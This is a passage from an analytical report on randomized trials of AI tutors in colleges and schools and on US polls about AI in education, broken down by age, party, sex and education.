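The study used a crossover design, in which every student took both kinds of lesson. Half had the AI lesson first and the classroom lesson the following week, and the other half had them in the opposite order. Each student therefore served as their own comparison, so differences in ability between the two groups mattered less.

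According to Oreopoulos and Low, learning gains were roughly twice as large with the AI tutor on a test straight after the lesson. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reports 194 students and an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. The tutor was compared with an existing course that Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette was already "very, very well taught" (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024).

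The trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI lesson can teach new material well, at least to Harvard students. But it covered only two lessons, and the researchers tested students immediately, before they had time to forget. It can't show whether students would have kept using the tutor for a whole term or how they would have done in the final exam.

### Trials in schools

School trials involve younger students and more supervision than most college courses, but they test some features of AI tutors that the college trials do not.

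A 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics gives the clearest comparison of a plain chatbot with a guarded tutor. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored lower on a later exam taken without it, by 17% according to The Machine Herald. A version that gave guidance as a tutor would avoided this harm. Bastani and fellow researcher Alp Sungu later worked on the 19-university trial, so its positive result did not come only from researchers who started out optimistic about AI.

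Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms spent about half their lessons on Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot. They set the objectives, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) on a test written by an outside organization, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google compares this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, but its benchmark comes from low- and middle-income countries, where a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

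Stronger students gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of earlier achievement, so it would be about 0.45 SD for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 SD for a student one below. Google sells AI products, so it had an interest in a good result, but it registered its plan in advance and hired the outside organization to run the tests.

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Over two school years, some grades used it with Khan Academy's practice exercises in daily remedial mathematics sessions, while other grades had their usual lessons in those sessions. The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what would be expected from the exercises without AI, based on earlier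 research.

The most likely reason is that students rarely used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Students usually didn't ask for help when they made a mistake during an exercise session, even though the tutor was one click away. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

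Another research team had the same problem with an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

### Why the results differ

The main trials differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| Trial | Use of the AI | Measure | Effect |
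|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | Optional, 15% of students tried it | Final grades | −0.37 SD |
| 19 universities | Built into the course, uneven use | Supervised exams without AI | +0.32 SD |
| Harvard physics | The lesson itself | Test straight after the lesson | +0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| High-school mathematics, plain chatbot | During practice | Later exam without AI | 17% lower scores |
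| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons, 69% of students reached 12 hours | Outside mathematics test | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Optional help during required practice | District mathematics test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

The design of the tutor probably explains part of the pattern. Bastani's trial is the best evidence, because it gave students different versions of the same model and only the unrestricted version did harm. But in Tennessee, a tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers had little effect because students didn't ask it much.

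Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors designing the AI themselves. Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they could choose the materials and switch on the guided mode, but few used it. The 19-university trial recruited people who had already committed to a plan, then gave them workshops, sample instructions and regular meetings. Li and colleagues left two AI classes out of their main estimate, one because the instructor never got the tools working and the other because students did not hear enough about them. They got similar results with those classes included, so the exclusion doesn't account for the gain. If the Maryland researchers had dropped every class in which the assistant went largely unused, they would have had few left. The contrast suggests that instructors' effort matters more than the settings they are given.

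Students' use of AI tutors is closely tied to the teacher's role. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini because using it was the lesson. Barshay describes a similar pattern with Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Teachers in an Arizona school district assigned problems on it, and about half of 6,000 students solved at least two a week. Those students had higher test scores than similar students who used it less, but they were not randomly assigned, and keener students may have practised more.

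Timing also seems to matter. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results on a later test when AI help was part of an exercise that students had to master before moving on. The gains were only marginally significant, but they suggest that the software could address the problem in Tennessee by starting a conversation after a mistake, so that students would not have to decide to ask for help. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

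The choice of measure can even reverse a result. If Bastani's team had looked only at practice problems, the plain chatbot would have seemed to help. The Maryland study used final grades, which are hard to interpret because they can combine supervised exams with homework that students may have done with AI. If participation counted towards the grade, the large fall in recorded participation could have lowered grades even if students had learned as much.

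An AI tutor's effect also depends on what it is compared with. Students in Tennessee's comparison classes had small-group teaching and other mathematics software, so the AI tutor could add less than it would where students had no help.

Most of these trials used models well behind the current ones. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, which would have helped the instructor at the 19 universities whose tools were too inaccurate to use. But that alone would not have persuaded the 85% of Maryland's students who didn't open the assistant to try it.

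### Which reasons for supporting or opposing AI tutors the trials bear on

Quinnipiac didn't ask people why they supported or opposed AI tutoring, but the trials can test some of the likely reasons.

One possible reason for opposition is the fear that students will learn less. The evidence supports this fear for chatbots that simply give answers. For tutors that an instructor has designed and built into a course, the best evidence is against it, at least in applied science and mathematics. Maryland's result is a reason to test such tools before adopting them, but it is too uncertain to show that AI tutors lower grades.

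A common argument in favour is that AI could give every student the kind of help that only some can now afford. This argument is strongest on cost, since the Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring in schools often costs several thousand dollars. But human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average, roughly four times the gain in Tennessee, and most of the Tennessee gain probably came from the practice exercises. The trials also provide little evidence that AI tutors narrow gaps between students. Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone, and at Maryland the estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to college.

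None of the three college trials compared an AI tutor with a human one. The Maryland trial compared courses with and without an AI assistant, the trial at 19 universities compared classes using AI with classes still waiting for it, and the Harvard trial compared an AI tutor with a classroom lesson. The trials are therefore most relevant to respondents who pictured AI as an addition, and they provide almost no evidence on whether students would be worse off if a college replaced its tutors with AI.

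The Google and Eedi trial comes closer, since it compared AI-drafted messages with human tutoring, but a person still approved every message and the students believed they were talking to a human. They may have tried harder because they thought someone was paying attention, so a college that told students an AI was drafting the messages might get a different result.

Some people value human contact for its own sake, so higher test scores wouldn't answer their objection to AI tutoring. A human tutor may notice that a student has stopped sleeping, or may be the first person on campus to learn a new student's name. The trials measured mathematics, physics and final grades, but they offer a few clues about contact. Students at Maryland who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. One professor at the 19 universities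 also reported fewer emails about logistics, which is no great loss, and fewer visits to office hours, which might be a more serious one.

When researchers in the 19-university trial asked students what they disliked or would improve, only 3% of those who answered wanted continued human support, and about 9% wanted less AI. But these students still had their instructors, and most students in the AI classes didn't respond to the survey.

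AI tutoring could also increase human contact. Kestin and his colleagues suggest using it to introduce new material outside class, so that teachers can spend class time on harder problems and group work. Students would get that time only if the college used the hours it saved for teaching. To find out, a college could track visits to tutors and office hours, along with exam scores, before and after it introduced the AI.

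## Whether AI does more harm than good in education: results from other polls

The April questions were about particular uses of AI in colleges. Three weeks earlier, in its March AI poll, Quinnipiac asked a different sample of adults whether AI will do more good or more harm in education. Sixty-four percent expected more harm, 27% expected more good, and 9% had no opinion. That 37-point gap is wider than the gap on AI screening, the least popular use in the April poll.

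Interviewers asked the same question about two other parts of life. Respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives by 55% to 34%, but were almost evenly split on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. Their views on AI evidently varied by area, and they were most pessimistic about education.

### The change since April 2025

Quinnipiac asked the education question in the same words in its poll of 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025. That year, 54% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, and 32% expected more good than harm. Both polls gave the same definition of AI first and asked about education right after asking about daily life.

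The 10-point rise in expected harm is too large to be chance. Quinnipiac gave a margin of error of ±2.5 points in 2025 and ±3.3 in 2026, but the 2025 figure matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it seems to leave out the design effect. If the design effect was the same in both years (about 1.58), the margin on the change is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 882 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 986) = 0.044

or 4.4 points, where 882 and 986 are the effective sample sizes.

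Part of the rise came from fewer people having no opinion. Their share fell from 15% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026). Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 63% to 70%, a smaller increase than in the headline figures.

Views of AI in daily life worsened by about as much. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good there rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in Quinnipiac's AI poll released on 30 September. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between the first two polls. People view AI in education more negatively than AI in daily life, but the past year's decline looks like part of a broader change in views of AI.

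General pessimism, not only about AI, could well have added to the rise. Fortune (2026) quotes Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, who sees "a general negative vibe about everything in the country right now". In an August 2026 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, only about two in ten Americans thought schools did a good or excellent job of teaching critical thinking. But general pessimism does not explain the gap between education and health care in March well, and 58% of adults still gave colleges good marks in April.

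### Which generations changed their minds

Most of the movement was among people aged roughly 30 to 60:

| Generation | More harm, April 2025 | More harm, March 2026 | More good, April 2025 | More good, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born from 1997) | 64% | 68% | 31% | 29% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 53% | 66% | 34% | 27% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 53% | 67% | 34% | 26% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 51% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
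| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 42% | 47% | 24% | 24% |

Quinnipiac gives no margins of error for these groups. If a group had 300 people in each poll, the margin on a change would be about 10 points, so the increases among millennials and Gen X are probably real and the one among Gen Z could be chance. Gen Z was already pessimistic in 2025, and the next two generations have caught up. This might be because many of them have children in school or college, but Quinnipiac did not publish separate results for parents.

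Young adults were not always pessimistic about AI in education. In an older YouGov poll, probably from 2023, people under 30 were more likely to expect AI to affect school education positively (39%) than negatively (22%), while people over 65 leaned heavily the other way. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI as a whole does more harm than good has also risen, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

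Views have changed even more among people who consider themselves well informed. In April 2025, those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI expected it to do more good than harm in education, by 52% to 40%. In March 2026, those who said the same expected more harm than good, by 67% to 29%. Only 12% to 14% of respondents put themselves in this group, so each figure is imprecise, but the 27-point rise in expected harm is more than twice its margin of error. The kind of people in the group may also differ between the two years, because someone who felt expert in 2025 may feel less so now.

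### Concern about thinking for oneself

In the April 2025 poll, 83% of adults were very (54%) or somewhat (29%) concerned that AI would diminish the ability of "the youngest generation" to think for themselves. The total was the same among Gen Z, though fewer were very concerned (44%).

The 83% who were concerned can't be compared directly with the 54% who expected more harm than good in education at the time, because the question was only about how much one harm worried people. A respondent could be somewhat concerned and still think the benefits greater. At least 15% of respondents must have been both concerned and expecting more good than harm, since 32% expected more good than harm. The question was also about a whole generation, including children who have never used AI for schoolwork as well as college students.

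### How other pollsters asked about harm

Quinnipiac's question on education, like its April question on learning, had no middle option. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, included one. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults from a probability-based online panel what impact AI would have on "education and skill-development" over the next 10 years. Forty percent expected a negative impact, 29% expected a positive one, and 25% chose the middle option, that the two would be equal.

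When people were given a middle option, expected harm was still the most common view but no longer the majority view. The middle option can't account for the whole difference from Quinnipiac, because among people who chose a side, 58% in the Annenberg survey expected harm, compared with 70% in Quinnipiac's. The mention of skills may have made people think of adults learning for work, and some people may be more or less willing to take a strong position on the phone than on a screen.

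Annenberg also found that opinions differed greatly with AI use. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 44% expected it to have a positive impact on education and 31% a negative one. Among non-users, 14% expected a positive impact and 49% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid using it.

Gallup's survey with Bentley University, which Semafor reported in late July, also offered a middle option, but asked about AI in general. Thirty-nine percent said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts. The harm figure was up from 31% in 2025, consistent with Quinnipiac's trend, but it had been 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac first asked in 2025, so its polls could not have detected an earlier low in optimism. One Gallup result was more favourable to AI, as the share who think it helps students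 with homework or studying better than people do rose from 26% in 2023 to 29%.

New America's *Americans Are Skeptical About AI Use in Higher Education* (2024) reports the oldest of these polls and the only one specifically about college students. The think tank added questions about AI to its annual survey on higher education that year. It found that 53% of adults thought students' use of AI had a negative effect on their learning, 27% a positive effect and 18% no effect. It also found that 46% expected use of AI by faculty and staff to make their support for students worse, while a third expected it to help.

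New America's 26-point gap is much wider than the 5-point gap between "avoid learning" and "learn" in Quinnipiac's April poll. New America asked about the effect of using AI, while Quinnipiac asked why students use it, so the difference doesn't show that the public has become more favorable toward students' use of AI since 2024. A respondent might believe that students use chatbots to learn but end up learning less.

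### Schools that use AI and schools that avoid it

Support for AI in schools depends heavily on what it is used for. Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, reports on that year's PDK poll, an annual survey about public schools. This is the same poll that found wide support for teaching about technology in schools, and it surveyed 1,005 adults from 21 to 30 June 2025.

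| Use of AI in schools | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring students | 65% | 60% |
| Teachers preparing lesson plans | 62% | 49% |
| Students preparing homework | 43% | 38% |

All three fell, but Gallup ran the earlier PDK polls and Christopher Newport University ran the 2025 one. A new pollster can change results by drawing its sample differently. The two 5-point drops are also close to what chance could produce in samples of about a thousand. Only the fall for lesson plans is clearly larger. Jonathan Collins, a political scientist at Columbia University's Teachers College, pointed out that many respondents chose plain "support" or "oppose" over the "strongly" versions, so opinions could still change.

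NBC News has asked more bluntly whether schools should have AI at all. KYMA's *NBC News poll shows Americans’ views on AI*, published by February 2026, reports that 53% said schools that integrate AI into the classroom better prepare students for the future, while 47% favoured schools that prohibit it. NBC asked about AI in schools again in a poll published in September with SurveyMonkey, an online survey company. Country 92-5's *Most Americans Think AI Is Doing More Harm Than Good In Schools* (2026), a Connecticut radio station's AI-assisted summary of the poll, says most adults thought AI was doing more harm than good in education and growing numbers preferred schools that avoid it.

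The summary gives no percentages. It says "a significant portion" of adults now favour schools that avoid AI, which would also have described the earlier 47%. The direction fits the other polls, but the summary doesn't show that a majority now wants schools without AI.

### Expecting harm and wanting AI taught

In April, 74% of US adults said it is important to teach college students to use AI. If that figure and the 64% from March are both right, at least 38% of adults (64 + 74 − 100) expect AI to harm education but still think it is important to teach students to use it. Sampling error could lower that minimum to about a third.

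The April poll has a similar overlap. By the same arithmetic, at least 21% of its respondents must have said both that students use AI to avoid learning and that teaching AI is important. They make up at least 45% of those who gave the first answer.

In a poll of schoolteachers by NPR and the polling company Ipsos, 54% said AI was making it harder for students to develop critical thinking, according to K-12 Dive. Nearly eight in ten thought schools should teach responsible use of AI, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). At least about three in ten teachers must therefore have said both.

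The two answers are logically consistent, because one is a prediction and the other is a recommendation. There are at least four plausible reasons why so many people give both.

People may think AI is coming whatever schools do. Mallory Newall of Ipsos interpreted the teachers' answers this way, saying, "It's not going away." But none of these polls asked whether people regard AI as inevitable. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people surprised by the pace could still believe that schools can keep AI out.

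Others may expect jobs to require AI skills. The published results offer rough, mixed evidence for this. Half of employed people with a four-year degree told Quinnipiac in March that they use AI at work, compared with 22% of other workers, and in April people with degrees were more supportive than others of teaching it. But Gen Z was the generation most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (81%), and adults under 35 were the least likely to call teaching AI important. Expecting fewer jobs is different from expecting jobs to require AI skills, though, and a young person who expects few openings may doubt that any course would help.

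A third possibility is that people see teaching AI as a way to limit its harm. The teachers' support for "responsible" use fits this explanation, but Quinnipiac's question included no such word. Quinnipiac could test this explanation with its existing interviews. If people want AI taught because they fear misuse, respondents who said students use AI to avoid learning should be at least as likely to support teaching it as those who said students use it to learn. The published tables don't include that comparison.

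The other polls offer little support for a final possible explanation, that "education" made people think of young children in March, whereas the April questions were explicitly about college. New America asked about college students and still found that a majority expected harm. Support for AI tutoring was also higher for schools in the PDK poll (60%) than for colleges in Quinnipiac's (44%), the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly wanted to protect children. Because the polls differ in wording and date, a better test would be to ask part of one sample about elementary schools and the rest about colleges.

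I would put most weight on the second and third explanations, but the evidence for either is thin.

### Why the April answers show no trend

Quinnipiac published no earlier results for its four April questions, and no previous Quinnipiac poll is known to have asked them. Its March trend tables go back to April 2025 for most AI questions and to May 2023 for one about workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI. The May 2023 poll also asked whether AI would help or threaten humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. An October 2025 Quinnipiac poll about colleges covered federal control, tuition and financial aid, according to *Most Americans Oppose Expanding Washington's Role in Higher Education*, a summary by NAICU, an association of private colleges.

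The closest earlier question, from April 2025, was about AI screening of job applications. Thirty percent of adults were comfortable with it and 64% were not. The results were similar a year later for AI screening of college applications, which 30% supported and 59% opposed. But this doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because the questions were about different institutions and being comfortable with a practice is different from supporting it.

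The difference between PDK's 60% support for AI tutoring in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 44% in 2026 likewise doesn't show that support collapsed. To measure a trend, Quinnipiac would have to ask the same questions again, preferably in the same order. With another sample of the same size and design, the margin of error on a change would be about 5 points, so opposition to AI tutoring would have to rise from 52% to at least 57%, or fall to 47% or below, before anyone could be fairly confident that opinion had changed.

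## How answers differ by age, party, sex and education

Of the four age groups in the Higher Ed Poll, adults aged 18 to 34 were the most sceptical on every AI question. They were the least likely to call teaching AI important and the most likely to say that students use it to avoid learning. They were also the most opposed to AI screening and AI tutoring. Party and sex mattered less, and mainly on tutoring and screening. These are the results the Quinnipiac University Poll published for each group:

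| Group | Teaching AI is important | Students use AI to avoid learning | Oppose AI screening | Oppose AI tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 74% | 47% | 59% | 52% |
| 18–34 | 66% | 58% | 66% | 63% |
| 35–49 | 76% | 48% | 57% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 83% | 43% | 58% | 51% |
| 65 and over | 77% | 35% | 52% | 43% |
| Republicans | 76% | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Democrats | 77% | 45% | 67% | 58% |
| Independents | 77% | 51% | 60% | 54% |
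| Men | 77% | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Women | 73% | 47% | 61% | 57% |
| Associate's degree or higher | 81% | 51% | 63% | 53% |
| No degree | 70% | 45% | 57% | 51% |
| Employed, involved in hiring | 76% | 55% | 64% | 54% |
| Employed, not involved in hiring | 73% | 53% | 66% | 53% |

### How large the age gap is

Older people were much more likely to give no opinion. On screening, 18% of those aged 65 and over had none, compared with 8% of those under 35. Opposition was therefore 14 points lower among the oldest adults than the youngest, but support was only 4 points higher (30% against 26%). Comparing opposition alone makes older adults seem more favorable to screening than they are.

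One way to allow for this is to count only people who took a side. Among the youngest adults, opposition to screening is then 66 / (66 + 26) = 71.7%, and among the oldest it is 52 / (52 + 30) = 63.4%. The same calculation for each question gives:

| Question | Gap between youngest and oldest, as published | Gap among those with a view |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching AI is important | 11 points | 15 points |
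| Students use AI to avoid learning | 23 points | 20 points |
| Oppose AI screening | 14 points | 8 points |
| Oppose AI tutoring | 20 points | 17 points |

Excluding people without an opinion widens the gap on teaching, because older people's missing answers had been lowering the share who called it important. It nearly halves the gap on screening. Even this smaller gap depends on the assumption that people without an opinion would split the same way as the rest of their age group. If all the undecided older people were opposed, opposition among those 65 and over would be 70%, above the 66% recorded for young adults.

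Quinnipiac doesn't publish the size of each age group. In its document for the May survey, Quinnipiac University (2026) says that margins of error for subgroups are available on request. As an assumption, suppose that each age group had an effective sample of 150. That is somewhat cautious, since dividing the whole poll's effective sample of 784 into four equal groups would give 196 each. The margin on the gap in "avoid learning" is then

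1.96 × √((0.58 × 0.42 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 150) = 0.11

or 11 points, about half the 23-point gap. The effective samples would have to be as small as 35 people per group before a gap that large could easily be chance. The tutoring gap is also safe on the same assumption. The 8-point gap on screening among people with a view is not, because its margin is about 11 points.

The share who said "avoid learning" fell with each older group, but support for tutoring was 35% among people under 35 and 49%, 46% and 48% in the three older groups. Support for teaching AI was highest among people aged 50 to 64, while those aged 35 to 49 were the most likely to call it "very important" (50%).

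The 35% also needs some caution. In the Sine Institute's online poll seven months earlier, 49% of people in the same age range supported universities using AI for personalized learning and tutoring. People may answer differently online, but the gap suggests that young adults' opposition depends a good deal on how a pollster describes the idea, and "personalized learning" is an attractive phrase.

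### Why young adults are more sceptical

Most people in the youngest group, aged 18 to 34, are not college students, so the group's answers do not show what students in particular think. About 5% of Americans aged three and over were in college in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Enrollment Data* (2026). The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *New Census Statistics Show Black Enrollments at All Levels of Education* puts the number at 17 million, including graduate students. Roughly 75 million Americans are aged 18 to 34, so even if every college student were in that age range, fewer than one in four people in it would be students.

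Some of young adults' extra scepticism about AI tutoring almost certainly comes from those who have left college or never went. Suppose students make up 23% of young adults and the other 77% oppose AI tutoring at the same rate as people aged 35 to 49, which is 48%. Even if every student were opposed, opposition among young adults would reach only 60%, short of the 63% Quinnipiac found.

#### Familiarity with AI

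Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy pointed out that the generation most sceptical about AI and learning was the one "most likely to be familiar with the workings of AI in the classroom". Abrams (2026) makes a broader argument in the Washington Examiner article *The kids are right about AI*, finding it noteworthy that young people use AI the most and are also the most opposed to it.

The correlation between AI use and scepticism is weaker than it sounds. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives results by age from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, who were slightly more likely to use them daily (34% against 31%). If using AI made people sceptical, the two groups should have had similar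 views, but 48% of the younger group expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 39% of the older one. Quinnipiac's age brackets are a little different, but opposition to tutoring drops at about the same age, between the two groups that use chatbots most.

Differences between age groups also don't show how individuals' use of AI affects their opinion of it. Young adults could use AI more and dislike it more than older adults do, even if the heaviest users among them like it best. The Annenberg survey found that frequent AI users were much more hopeful about its effect on education than non-users. That result covers adults of all ages, so it may not hold for young adults, but it makes it hard to believe that using AI by itself makes people oppose it.

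Malloy's version is only about AI in the classroom, so the comparison with people in their forties doesn't contradict it. Someone who finished college at 22 in spring 2023, at the end of the first academic year with ChatGPT, was about 25 when Quinnipiac called. Ages 26 to 34 make up about half of the 18-to-34 range, and people of those ages had mostly left college before chatbots arrived. Some will have gone back to study or have younger siblings in college, and others may teach, but many must know about AI in the classroom only second-hand.

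#### Experience of other students' misuse

More specifically, young adults may have seen classmates or friends use AI to get out of work. Students in the Dartmouth survey reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves, and people who believe their peers misuse AI would tend to answer "avoid learning", whether or not that belief is accurate.

Students also worry about what AI does to their own thinking. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites an Inside Higher Ed survey of 1,038 students at two- and four-year colleges, 40% of whom worried that AI was reducing their own and their peers' ability to think independently. Early in 2026, Gallup asked members of Gen Z whether AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult. According to Route Fifty, 83% of Gen Z adults thought this at least somewhat likely, as did 74% of those still in school. The worry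 therefore extends beyond current students, and it may even grow after they leave school.

This explanation best fits the question about learning, where the age gap is largest. It also fits tutoring fairly well, because someone who has watched friends copy answers from a chatbot may expect students to misuse an AI tutor in the same way. It doesn't apply to screening, which is done by colleges rather than students, but the age gap there is small once people without an opinion are left out. It fits teaching less well, because a young adult who has seen AI misused could reasonably want colleges to teach better habits, and Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found strong demand among students for building AI into the curriculum effectively.

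#### Jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published three days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, described young adults as frightened by AI, poorly prepared by their schools and facing a tough job market for graduates. In Quinnipiac's March AI poll, Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs.

Pew's figures don't show young adults standing out in this way. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Seventy-three percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49, 72% of those aged 50 to 64 and 63% of those 65 and over. The prospect of fewer jobs could still matter more to people starting their careers. But it isn't clear why fear for one's job would lead anyone to say that students use AI to avoid learning, and it might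 just as well make people keener on AI courses.

Students may see the threat differently. At Dartmouth, 84% of respondents told Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon that AI was changing the nature of jobs in their chosen field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth graduates have better prospects than most, so this is weak evidence about young adults in general.

#### Resentment and general worry

Fortune (2026) suggests that adults embraced AI first and then presented it to young people as a requirement, through school AI-literacy rules and employers' expectations. This cultural explanation could help explain why young adults were the least keen on having colleges teach AI. Among its evidence, Fortune cites a 2026 Gallup survey in which nearly three-quarters of school students said their schools had rules on using AI for schoolwork, up from 51% a year earlier. However, some of those rules may restrict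 AI use rather than require it.

General worry about AI is not enough to explain the age gap. In the June Pew survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but so were 59% of people 65 and over, the group most favourable to AI tutoring in Quinnipiac's poll. However, young adults' concern is newer. McClain and Park show that in 2024 only 39% of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 59% of the oldest group. If attitudes to AI in colleges changed along with general concern, a poll two years earlier might have found a much smaller age gap, or none.

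Experience of misuse seems the most promising of these explanations because it bears directly on the question that divided the age groups most. The poll can't confirm it, since none of the published questions asked whether respondents were students or used AI. Quinnipiac did ask people with degrees when they graduated, and 13% said 2020 or later. That is roughly 85 people, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so separate results for recent graduates could reveal a difference only if it were very large.

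### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats and Republicans disagree far more about colleges than about AI. Eighty-three percent of Democrats said colleges do a good or excellent job of educating students, compared with 27% of Republicans. But nearly equal shares called teaching AI important (77% and 76%), and 45% of each party said students use AI to avoid learning.

In all three party groups, the share who called teaching AI important was higher than the 74% among all adults. This is possible because the total also includes people who named another party or none, whose answers the release doesn't report separately. They made up 13% of the sample in Quinnipiac's May survey. If their share was similar in April, only about 55% of them would have called teaching AI important.

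Democrats were more opposed to both uses by colleges, by 58% to 45% on tutoring and 67% to 54% on screening. The margin of error on each 13-point gap is about 10 points, based on sample sizes estimated from the party shares in May, so both gaps are probably real but could be quite small. Leaving out people with no opinion makes little difference.

Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Lower use therefore does not explain Democrats' opposition to AI.

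Attitudes to the industry are a more likely cause. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the parties were level by 2025. Democrats have since become the more hostile party on some measures. A Fox News poll of voters found that 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Axios links the shift to both the change of president and faster progress in AI. People who distrust AI companies might accept that students need to understand the technology but not want colleges to give those companies a role in teaching or admissions.

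Party differences can't fully explain the 20-point age gap on tutoring. Even if every young adult were a Democrat and everyone 65 and over a Republican, the 13-point difference between the parties would account for only 13 of those points. The parties gave the same answer on learning, so party would account for none of the age gap on that question.

### Men and women

Half of men supported AI tutoring, compared with 38% of women. The margin of error on this 12-point difference is about 7 points, since men and women each made up about half of the sample. Men were also more likely to support screening (35% against 26%), but nearly equal shares of men and women opposed it because more women gave no opinion. On teaching, more men than women answered "very important" (47% against 38%), but the total shares who called it important differed by only 4 points.

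Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in attitudes to AI generally. 17% of women expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years and 33% for the worse, while men were about evenly split. Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men used them daily, compared with 20% of women. Gallup also found a gap in daily use among college students, with 27% of male students and 17% of female students using AI in their coursework every day.

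Men use AI more often than women and are more favourable to AI tutoring, while young adults use it the most of any age group, or close to it, and are the least favourable. Familiarity can't be pushing both groups' opinions in the same direction, unless men and young adults are having very different experiences with AI.

Beliefs about how students behave can't explain why men and women disagree about tutors either, because 47% of both said students use AI to avoid learning. Nor do those beliefs explain the disagreement between the parties. Among age groups, however, suspicion of students and opposition to tutors do rise together, at least when comparing the youngest and oldest groups.

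Young adults, Democrats and women, who were more opposed to AI tutoring, also rated colleges more highly than the groups they are compared with. Sixty-nine percent of adults under 35 said colleges educate students well, compared with 53% of those 65 and over, as did 64% of women and 52% of men. People who value what colleges do now may be more reluctant to see software do part of it. But adults aged 35 to 49 rated colleges more highly than those aged 50 to 64 and were, if anything, slightly less opposed to AI tutors. The pattern may also reflect overlap between the groups, since young adults and women lean Democratic.

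### Degree holders and people involved in hiring

Among people with an associate's degree or higher, 81% called teaching AI important, compared with 70% of people without a degree. That difference is well beyond its margin of error of about 6 points. People with degrees were a little more sceptical on two other questions. They were more likely to say students avoid learning and more likely to oppose screening, by six points each, but differences of that size could be chance. The two groups gave almost the same answers on tutoring.

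Among people involved in hiring, 32% supported colleges using AI to screen applications, compared with 27% of other workers, a difference well within sampling error. The two groups' answers on learning and tutoring differed by no more than two points.

People involved in hiring were about as likely to oppose screening (64%) as workers with no part in hiring (66%). Both groups were more opposed than adults overall (59%). Quinnipiac asked only employed people the hiring question, and they were 60% of adults, so opposition among everyone else must have been about 50%. Many of those people are retired, and 79% of respondents aged 65 and over were not employed, so the difference between people involved in hiring and all adults probably has more to do with age than with hiring.

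### From teaching to tutoring to screening

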